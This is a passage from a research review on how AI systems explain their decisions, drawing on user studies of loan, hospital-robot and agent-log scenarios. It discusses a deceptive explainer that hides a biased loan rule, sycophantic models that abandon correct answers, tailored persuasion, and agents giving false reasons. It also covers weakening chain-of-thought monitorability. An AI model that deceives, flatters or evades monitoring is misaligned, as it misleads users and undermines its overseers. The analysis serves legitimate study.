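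| Group | Accuracy | Agreed with the system | Switched when it was right | Kept own answer when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 62% | 74% | 35% | 57% |
| Dashboard | 65% | 86% | 50% | 29% |
| Chat with prepared questions | 67% | 89% | 60% | 23% |
| Steered chat | 64% | 85% | 52% | 26% |
| Language-model chat | 63% | 89% | 48% | 11% |

According to the paper's abstract, conversation improved understanding and trust compared with the dashboard, but the paper's tests don't support this. Felt understanding did not differ significantly between the dashboard and the two chats with prepared questions. People with explanations scored higher than those without on one trust scale, but the dashboard and the chats did not differ significantly on any trust scale. The language-model group did significantly worse on the objective measure of understanding than the other three groups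 with explanations.

Every explanation format increased over-reliance. People who saw only predictions kept a correct answer 57% of the time when the advice was wrong, compared with 29% for those with the dashboard. The chats with prepared questions did not differ significantly from the dashboard, but the language-model chat was significantly worse, at 11%. Each person saw only three wrong predictions, so individual scores are imprecise. The researchers added the language-model group in a follow-up, so its members may have differed from the others.

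The accuracy figures suggest that the language-model group also chose poorly which of the system's answers to overrule. Someone who always followed the system would have scored 70%. The group overruled it in 11% of decisions and scored 63%, so the system had been right in about four out of five of those cases. Overruling it at random would have been a mistake in only seven out of ten.

He and colleagues suggest that the cause is the illusion of explanatory depth, and that people overestimated both the system's ability and their own understanding. They did not test this directly. A test could ask people to rate their understanding, have them demonstrate it, and then ask them to rate it again. *Beyond Satisfaction* (Shymanski, Brue and Sen, 2025) describes an earlier study by Chromik and colleagues in which people rated their understanding lower after such a test.

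The correlations in the loan study only partly fit an illusion of understanding. People who felt they understood the features better were less likely to keep a correct answer against wrong advice (r = −0.29), but the correlation was almost the same for objective understanding (r = −0.30), which shouldn't produce such an illusion. This may be partly because the objective measure gives high scores to people who base their decisions on the same features as the system, and someone who simply follows the system might do that too. The language-model group also reported no more trust than the other groups with explanations. Perhaps the assistant just argued persuasively for the predictions, since some participants asked it whether it thought an applicant was creditworthy.

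### When explanations help people catch errors

One-way explanations can have the same effect. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026), 240 people judged used-car prices with an AI system that was right 75% of the time. Written explanations made people follow the system's advice more often, whether it was right or wrong. Their decisions became more accurate overall, for the same reason the trusting nurse's did.

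Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026), in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, tested 320 people on predictions about incomes and students' results. Explanations written by a language model made people rely more on both correct and incorrect predictions, and accuracy did not change significantly.

*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) reports a better result on a different task, solving logic problems from the LSAT (the US law school entrance exam). With explanations from a language model, people agreed with 89.2% of correct predictions and recovered from 47.5% of wrong ones. With predictions alone, the figures were 62.5% and 27.5%. Since both rates were higher with explanations, people seem to have judged the predictions better rather than just trusted them more.

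This is probably because a logic problem contains everything a reader needs to check the argument, so a bad explanation can expose a bad answer, while a loan application doesn't show whether the applicant will repay. Mishra and colleagues cite research finding that whether people can verify a claim predicts their reliance better than whether they receive an explanation. So the hospital robot could help the nurse more by telling her things she can check, such as that the door is locked, than by assuring her that C is the best route.

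But people have to be willing to check what an agent tells them. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people who reported more trust in an AI system agreed with its advice more often (r = 0.43), while those who used the underlying evidence tended to report less trust. One participant wrote, "I didn't trust it so had to check what it claimed". If a friendly conversation raises trust, it may also make people check less.

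Dialogue might still improve judgement if it draws attention to disagreements. Mishra and colleagues describe a system that asked people for their opinion on each aspect of a decision and then discussed the points where it disagreed. People relied on it more appropriately than on conventional explanations. However, the steered chat in the loan experiment also started from people's own reasons and had no significant benefit.

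Lomo and Singh (2025), in *Interactive XAI and Appropriate Reliance*, propose to compare static charts with natural-language dialogue in a task where people try to detect deception. They plan to measure trust, confidence and what people learn. In the abstract, they hypothesize that dialogue will help people accept correct advice and reject incorrect advice, but this isn't evidence that it does.

### Being persuaded by the truth and by errors

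*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) compared conversation with a fixed message. In one experiment, 420 students answered questions about science, logic and probability, then received advice on five of them. A language model was instructed to argue for a particular answer, whether it was right or wrong. Some students discussed the answer with the model for up to five minutes, while others saw only a one-line hint naming it.

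Each student's last question was one they had already answered correctly, with 95% confidence on average, and the advice on it was always wrong. After the conversation, 42% of students switched to the wrong answer, compared with 17% after the hint. The hint gave no reasons, so the difference could come from the arguments rather than the exchange, and the same arguments in writing might have persuaded just as many students.

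Conversation did better on the earlier questions. When the students received no feedback and the advice contradicted their answer, conversation persuaded them 81% of the time if the advice was right and 48% if it was wrong. Hints persuaded them 25% and 32% of the time, respectively. Conversation made both kinds of advice more persuasive, but it increased the persuasiveness of right advice more. The evidence is weakened by the fact that all the right advice came from assistants that were right on every earlier question, and all the wrong advice from assistants that were wrong on every one. The larger gain for right advice was also too small to detect on the first question.

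Students learned whether an assistant was reliable from seeing the correct answers, not from talking to it. Those who saw the correct answer after each question later accepted wrong advice 67% of the time from an assistant that had been accurate and 21% of the time from one that had been inaccurate. Without that feedback, the rates were 38% and 48%, which was not a significant difference.

Feedback may also explain why people in Kruschel and colleagues' study could improve on a flawed prediction model with either a chat or a fixed page of answers. The researchers had told everyone that the model was imperfect and shown them its errors during practice. The nurse gets less feedback because she never sees how long the other routes would have taken. A record of the robot's predicted and actual times for past deliveries might help her judge the robot better than another conversation would.

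### An agent that remembers the conversation

An agent can use what it learns about a listener to explain its reasons more clearly, but also to persuade. In Rahman, Cowan and Desai (2026), *Annie, Are You Okay?*, 240 people ranked three shares, discussed them with an AI and ranked them again. The AI argued for a ranking the researchers had assigned in advance. For half the participants, it fitted its arguments to their circumstances and values, using the same evidence it gave the others. Of these participants, 59.2% reconsidered their ranking, compared with 35.0% of the others.

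The tailored arguments had no detectable effect on how people rated the AI's trustworthiness or correctness. People noticed the tailoring and said they felt more influenced, but they still changed their rankings. All the rankings were defensible, so the study measured influence rather than error. But an agent that tailored its arguments this way could presumably promote a bad decision too, and satisfaction surveys might not reveal this.

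Memory can also help a dishonest agent avoid contradicting itself. *On Interactive Explanations as Non-Monotonic Reasoning* (Paulino-Passos and Toni, 2022) models an explainer that sees the whole history of inputs and outputs each time it explains something. The explainer could use this history to improve its explanations, or to mislead the listener without being caught.

Suppose a loan system secretly favours one district. It refuses an applicant who earns £25,000, and the explainer gives the reason as "income below £30,000". A tester then enters an applicant from the favoured district who earns £24,000, and the system approves the loan. An explainer without memory might give the reason as "income above £20,000", which would also have qualified the first applicant. An explainer with memory could give it as "income below £30,000, but ten years with the same employer".

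The second answer is hard to fault because people normally let a specific rule override a general one. Paulino-Passos and Toni use this principle to show how explanations that seem to conflict can be consistent, but it also lets a dishonest explainer invent exceptions. They call an explainer "interaction-stable" if it never replaces an explanation it has already given. This would stop the lender's explainer from rewriting its first reason, but not from adding an exception to it.

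Questions can still expose the deception. The tester could enter the first applicant again and change only the district. She could also start a new session and ask about the same cases in a different order, which would give the explainer a different history. Paulino-Passos and Toni cite Le Merrer and Trédan, who argue that an explanation of a single decision can always hide the use of a protected feature, but that repeated queries can reveal inconsistencies. A listener who receives one message and can't reply can't test the explanation this way. But even consistent answers may not give the agent's real reasons.

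### When the agent gives way

A listener can also influence the agent. If the porter has seen a barrier across route C, the robot should correct its map and replan. If he is mistaken, it should tell him why. A language model might instead agree with him just because he objected, a tendency called sycophancy. It could reply, "You're right, C is a poor choice," while the robot's planner kept the same map and route.

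*Talked Out of the Truth* (2026) offers a way to distinguish a model giving in to the user from one correcting a mistake. It classes a model's reconsideration as sycophantic if the model moves towards a wrong belief because the user stated it, rather than because of new evidence. Most measurements record only whether an answer changes. They also concern answers to questions rather than explanations of an agent's decisions, so they show that the risk of sycophancy is real but not how often it would affect an explanatory dialogue.

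*Challenging the Evaluator* (2025) found that models were more likely to accept an objection if it came with reasoning, even when the reasoning was wrong. In *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026), just asking "Are you sure?" led models to change 4% to 11% of their answers. When users asserted something false, models switched from a correct judgement to an incorrect one in 13% to 27.5% of cases.

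Objections can also repair wrong answers, so Lee (2026), in *Room to Reconsider*, counted both effects. Lee gave small open models multiple-choice questions and then told them, "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" Let a be the share of answers that were right at first, c the share of wrong answers the model then corrected, and k the share of right answers it abandoned. The change in accuracy is

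Δ = (1 − a)c − ak

so objecting helps when a < c/(c + k).

The model Qwen3-4B started with 66% of its answers right. When it had to reply briefly to an objection, it corrected 12.3% of its wrong answers and abandoned 8.4% of its right ones, and its accuracy fell slightly. When it had room to reason, it corrected 43.2% and abandoned 13.6%, and its accuracy rose by 5.7 percentage points. With those rates, an objection improves accuracy only if the model starts with fewer than 76% of its answers right, so it would have lowered accuracy on a task where the model was already right 90% of the time.

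Other models did much worse. In *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026), two models abandoned about 42% and 43% of their right answers and corrected only 12.5% and 14% of their wrong ones. By Lee's formula, objecting would help these models only if fewer than about a quarter of their initial answers were right. *Not One Belief* (2026) likewise found that empty challenges led models to abandon right answers but not to correct wrong ones. That study used short factual questions, where a model may have no reasoning to redo.

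Lee's formula assumes that users object to right and wrong answers equally often. The porter should do better than the formula assumes if he objects mainly when he has seen a problem, because the decisions he disputes are more likely to be wrong. He also gives a reason that the robot can check.

Newer models vary widely in how they respond when a user objects. In *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, Huang and Zhang (2026) tested eleven models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google in about 760,000 runs, including controls without the user's objection. On moral questions, a fairly confident contrary opinion made GPT-5 mini change its verdict 38 percentage points more often than in the control, while a mild challenge without an opinion added only 5 points. Claude Opus 5 held its position. On arithmetic problems, one model reworked the calculation and corrected itself, while another gave up correct answers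 without showing any work.

An agent that keeps its answer when one user objects may therefore change it when another user words the objection differently. One precaution is to keep the language model from deciding what counts as a reason, as in the dialogue framework that takes every argument from an explicit knowledge base. The robot could also report whether it had changed its map and route, so that the porter would know whether it had made a correction or only replied politely.

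### Empty explanations and the cost of talking

A single explanation can still mislead, even though the agent has no chance to give in to the listener. Shymanski and colleagues asked 189 people to choose the best age for claiming Social Security, the US state pension, in a series of made-up cases. During practice, one group received useful explanations after each case, another received text that sounded like an explanation but added no information, and a third received none. In a later test, the group given useful explanations made smaller errors than the group given empty ones, but the two groups were about equally satisfied.

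A listener who can ask "why?" might discover that an explanation is empty, but she may not ask. *Is That Clear?* (2026) describes a study by Kim and colleagues in which explanations made people rely more on a language model's answers and could make them less willing to ask follow-up questions. Adding sources helped people reject wrong answers, although it could also discourage questions. So a single message that points to evidence may protect the listener better than an invitation to ask questions.

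The dashboard also took less time than any of the chats. In the loan experiment, participants spent an average of 22 minutes with predictions alone, 34 with the dashboard, 52 with the chat of prepared questions, 45 with the steered chat and 62 with the language model. These times include questionnaires, and people using a chat had to view at least two explanations per conversation, so the design accounts for some of the extra time. Even so, the language-model group took 28 minutes longer than the dashboard group over the same ten loans, and its decisions were no more accurate.

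Three minutes of questions would be worthwhile if they kept an urgent medicine from being sent into a spill. If the nurse had the same conversation about the same detour every evening, it would take an hour and a half of her time each month.

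## Explaining long runs of actions by language-model agents

The hospital robot needs only a sentence or two to explain why it took route C. An agent built on a language model may work for hours, reading documents, running programs and sending messages, before anyone looks at what it has done. Researchers call this sequence of actions a run, or trajectory. Explaining a run can mean accounting for hundreds of decisions, some of which depend on decisions the agent made hours earlier.

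Suppose the hospital asks such an agent to draw up next month's delivery timetable. It works overnight for 300 steps and leaves a one-page summary. In the morning, a nurse on Ward 6 notices that her ward no longer has a Sunday delivery and asks why. The agent made that change at step 212, and three entries in its log are relevant to her question.

| Step | Entry in the log |
|---|---|
| 38 | Reads a list on which Ward 6 is closed on Sundays, and copies this into its notes |
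| 150 | Reads a newer list on which Ward 6 is open all week, but leaves its notes unchanged |
| 212 | Cancels the Sunday delivery to Ward 6, with the comment "closed on Sundays" |

The summary doesn't mention the cancellation. A 500-word page has room for about 20 decisions at 25 words each, so a random selection would include step 212 only one time in 15. Explaining all 300 steps would take 7,500 words, or about half an hour of reading.

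The agent can do better by explaining the decisions that people are likely to ask about. But even if its page answers 70% of the questions staff have, and each of ten wards has one unrelated question, the chance that it answers all ten is 0.7¹⁰, or about 3%. No page of reasonable length can cover every reader's questions about 300 steps, so being able to ask matters more here than it did with three routes, when half a sentence was enough for every listener.

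The nurse may still need only one answer. If the agent traced the mistake to step 38 and pointed out the newer list at step 150, that would settle the matter. If it said only "The ward is closed on Sundays," she would have to object that it isn't.

She could ask because she noticed a missing delivery, but a manager who reads only the summary has no reason to ask about step 212. Suh, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Atlas*, argue that summaries and follow-up questions only partly help people review a long run, because reviewers also have to discover which decisions deserve attention. In their example, an agent runs 46 experiments overnight and adopts a scoring rule that discards partly correct answers. A researcher needs to know about the rule to interpret the results, but won't ask about it without knowing it exists.

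### From one prediction to a whole run

Chaduvula, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *From Features to Actions*, set out how explaining a run differs from explaining a prediction. A classifier computes an output y = f(x), and tools such as SHAP and LIME score the parts of the input x. A run is a sequence

τ = (s₀, a₀, o₀, s₁, a₁, o₁, …, s_T)

where s is the agent's internal state at each step, a is its action and o is what it then observes. The nurse is asking about the action at step 212, but the answer lies in what the agent observed at steps 38 and 150. Scoring the inputs at step 212 might pick out the note "closed on Sundays", but it wouldn't show that the note was out of date.

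The researchers first applied the scoring tools to a classifier that sorts job adverts into IT and other jobs. The rankings of important words stayed fairly stable when they slightly altered the input, with a correlation of 0.86 for a simple model and 0.61 for a neural network. They then examined agents' logs from 50 airline customer-service tasks and 33 web-research tasks. A language model read each log, without knowing whether the run had succeeded, and marked which of six kinds of problem it contained.

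In the airline tasks, the clearest sign of failure was losing track of the state of the task, as the timetable agent did at step 150. It appeared in 53% of failed runs and 19% of successful ones. Runs with this problem succeeded 37.5% of the time, compared with 73.5% for runs without it.

These figures are based on only 16 runs that had the problem. An exact test gives a p-value of about 0.03, which is weak evidence because the researchers checked six kinds of problem. The percentages also imply 19 failed runs, but the count elsewhere in the paper is 22. The web-research tasks add little evidence, because only two of those runs succeeded.

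Chaduvula and colleagues also trained a simple model to predict success from the six marks, and used SHAP to see which marks mattered most. This could help a developer decide what to fix across many runs, but the nurse couldn't use it to find out what went wrong in hers. The marks alone wouldn't be enough either, because each covers a whole run. They say that linking marks to log entries can locate the faulty step, but they don't report testing how often this works, and their study included no users.

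To explain runs, they recommend presenting each explanation with the evidence behind it and some check on its reliability. This is more useful to the nurse because she would receive the reason for the cancellation together with the entries from steps 38, 150 and 212, and could see the conflict herself.

### Several rounds inside the machine, one answer for the user

Finding the reason for an action can take much longer than stating it. In a pilot study for *LongMemEval-V2* (2026), a test of agents' memory, a language model answered questions about long runs better when it inspected the records over several steps than when it received them in a single prompt. The person asking doesn't need to see those steps.

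*Integrating Counterfactual Simulations with Language Models for Explaining Multi-Agent Behaviour* (Gyevnár, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) presents AXIS, a system that searches for reasons by experiment. When a user asks why a simulated car did something, a language model queries a simulator of the traffic. It can look up what a vehicle was doing, make a vehicle act differently, or add or remove one. After each result, it drafts an explanation and chooses its next query. It stops when it judges that it has enough information, or after ten rounds, and writes one final explanation for the user.

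In one example, the user asks why vehicle 0 moved into the left lane.

| Query | Result | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| What was vehicle 1 doing? | Changing lanes to the right | It was merging into vehicle 0's lane |
| What if vehicle 1 were not there? | Vehicle 0 stays in its lane | Vehicle 0 was reacting to vehicle 1 |
| What if vehicle 0 had kept to its lane? | Both vehicles continue in the same lane | Staying would have been less safe and less efficient |
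| What was vehicle 2 doing? | Giving way | It had no influence |

The user reads only the final explanation, which is that vehicle 1 had blocked vehicle 0's path and slowed it down. The repeated exchange is between the language model and the simulator, so the number of rounds needed to find an explanation is a poor predictor of the number needed to convey it. But the model can't learn what the user believes by questioning a simulator. If she thought vehicle 1 was parked, she might still need to object.

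Gyevnár and colleagues tested AXIS on ten driving scenarios with five language models. For comparison, each model also explained the same events without the simulator. Another language model, Claude 3.5, evaluated each explanation by comparing it with an expert's and using it to predict the car's goal and next action. In the table, the first figure in each pair is without the simulator and the second is with AXIS.

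| Model writing the explanation | Correctness (out of 5) | Goals predicted | Actions predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 3.00, 3.23 | 59%, 73% | 59%, 73% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 2.64, 3.18 | 50%, 73% | 59%, 45% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 3.14, 3.59 | 45%, 64% | 27%, 64% |
| o4-mini | 3.59, 4.23 | 55%, 68% | 59%, 55% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 3.73, 4.00 | 50%, 50% | 59%, 50% |

Correctness rose for all five models and goal prediction rose for four, but action prediction rose for only two and fell for three. With no explanation, the evaluator predicted 56% of goals and 53% of actions, so the explanations written without the simulator hardly helped it. The percentages fit a total of 22 questions, so a rise from 59% to 73% is three more right answers.

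The comparison also favours AXIS because Gyevnár and colleagues scored its best round, the draft the evaluator rated highest for correctness and general quality, but gave the models without the simulator one attempt each. Picking the best of several drafts would raise the correctness score even if the simulator didn't help. A fairer test would score the final explanation, which is the one the user receives.

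More rounds didn't help when the model never ran the right simulation. In scenarios where another driver behaved irrationally, the models mostly ignored the odd behaviour and never simulated a car breaking the rules. They also did poorly when a building hid a vehicle from view.

AXIS explained the actions of cars that ran on conventional planning algorithms, and applying it to the timetable agent would be harder. The explainer would need a copy of the hospital's records and email system so that it could rerun the night's work with one thing changed. It would also have to run each test several times, because a language model may act differently when given the same input twice.

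### Exploring a display

People can also look for reasons themselves if the display makes this easy. Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, tested four ways of showing a language model's solution to a school maths problem:

- ordinary paragraphs of text
- text that appears one step at a time, with coloured variables and a summary of the problem
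- lines of simplified computer code that users can step through
- a graph that connects each quantity to the ones calculated from it.

Interaction in this study means exploring a display. Users could press buttons to move back and forth, but they couldn't ask questions or get new answers.

The researchers analysed results from 125 undergraduates, who each used one format to check ten solutions. Nine of the solutions contained a planted error, and students who judged a solution wrong also had to identify the faulty step.

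| Format | Solutions judged correctly | Faulty step identified | Seconds per solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 73.5% | 66.1% | 64.7 |
| Step-by-step text | 80.6% | 79.3% | 59.5 |
| Code | 82.5% | 80.1% | 60.1 |
| Graph | 85.6% | 85.2% | 57.9 |

All three interactive formats did significantly better than plain text on both measures of accuracy. The differences in time between individual formats were not significant.

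The first column is weaker evidence than it looks, because a student who called every solution wrong would have scored 90%, more than any group. A format that only made people more suspicious would therefore also have raised the score. Identifying the faulty step is a better test because students can't do it through suspicion alone. The paper also prints the same test statistic for accuracy, finding the faulty step and time, which is almost certainly a copying error, though the separate comparisons with plain text have their own statistics.

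Besides buttons, the interactive formats added colours, a summary and a layout that kept the problem in view, so a well-designed static page might have achieved much of the gain over plain text. The solutions also had only four to seven steps. A graph of that size fits on a screen, but a graph of 300 steps would need its own summary.

Two small studies tested displays of actual agent runs. In *AgentGUI* (Zhao, Sohn and colleagues, 2026), eight people looked up facts about runs, such as how the agent had spent its time and what files it had produced. With the new display, they took 90 seconds per question and got 93% right, compared with 145 seconds and 80% with an existing display. Both displays offered the same kinds of information, so the layout probably made the difference, although one person's score of 50% pulled down the average for the existing display.

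Suh and colleagues asked 14 researchers to review two long runs, one in an ordinary chat workspace and one in Atlas, which adds a map of the options the agent pursued, postponed or ruled out. Participants could read the full transcript in both. They reported that Atlas made the agent's decisions clearer and the review less demanding, but these ratings don't show whether they understood the runs better.

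No user study has yet compared single-shot with multi-shot explanation of long runs by language-model agents. Zhao and colleagues compared two displays, and Suh and colleagues compared a map with a chat workspace. Researchers could test the difference directly by planting a mistake like the one at step 150 and giving one group a summary, a second the same summary and the chance to ask questions, and a third the summary with written answers to the likely questions. They would also have to avoid telling participants that there was a mistake to find, since the manager who reads the timetable agent's summary gets no such warning.

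### Whether the answers reflect what drove the agent

Answers to follow-up questions help only if they reflect what caused the agent's actions, and the same is true of a single summary or messages sent during the run. If an explanation is wrong, asking for more detail may lengthen it without correcting it.

The hospital robot's planner chooses a route from an explicit model, so people can inspect its reasons. A language-model agent leaves a log of its actions and often some visible reasoning, the text it writes while working on a problem. If its reason for an action appears in neither, any explanation it gives later is a reconstruction. Chaduvula and colleagues warn that even visible reasoning can differ from the real causes of an agent's behaviour, and they recommend checking each stated intention against what the agent did next.

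Recent models can also do more without writing anything down. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests new models before their release, warned in December that several of the properties that let people oversee AI systems are weakening (*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, 2026). The technical report behind this warning, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* by Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), adds that some are weakening faster than the institute had expected.

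The institute found that models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning. 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the research, reports that GPT-6 Astra solved maths problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing out any working. The earlier models that AISI tested could only solve problems that would take such a student about 6 minutes at most.

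Deciding whether to cancel a Sunday delivery takes far less than 40 minutes of thought, so a model like this could make the decision at step 212 without writing down any of its reasons. But the tests measured what models can do on maths problems, not how often agents give false or incomplete accounts of their work.

Visible reasoning will probably continue to become a less reliable guide as models improve. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) reaches this conclusion, and reports that models with better initial training on text also reason better without written steps. OpenAI's earlier *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* (March 2026) gave some reassurance. It found that models had difficulty changing their visible reasoning on request, which suggests that they would also have had difficulty hiding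 something in it. But the later study found that some kinds of training can increase models' control over their visible reasoning.

*Explaining Agent Intentions* (Montese, 2026) leaves open whether reliable explanations are always possible for agents that contain language models. People can check some parts of an agent's account more easily than others. The nurse can open the two lists and confirm that they disagree about Ward 6. This shows that the agent had wrong information in its notes, but not that the note caused the cancellation. The agent might have cancelled the delivery to save a trip and added "closed on Sundays" as a convenient reason.

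The hospital could test this by rerunning the agent from step 211 in a copy of its systems, ten times with the note and ten times without it. If the agent cancels the delivery every time with the note and only once without it, the note was probably the reason. If it cancels nine times out of ten without the note, the explanation is probably false, even if the agent repeats it every time it is asked. Such a test would be excessive for one missed delivery, but reasonable if the agent had cancelled a patient's operation.
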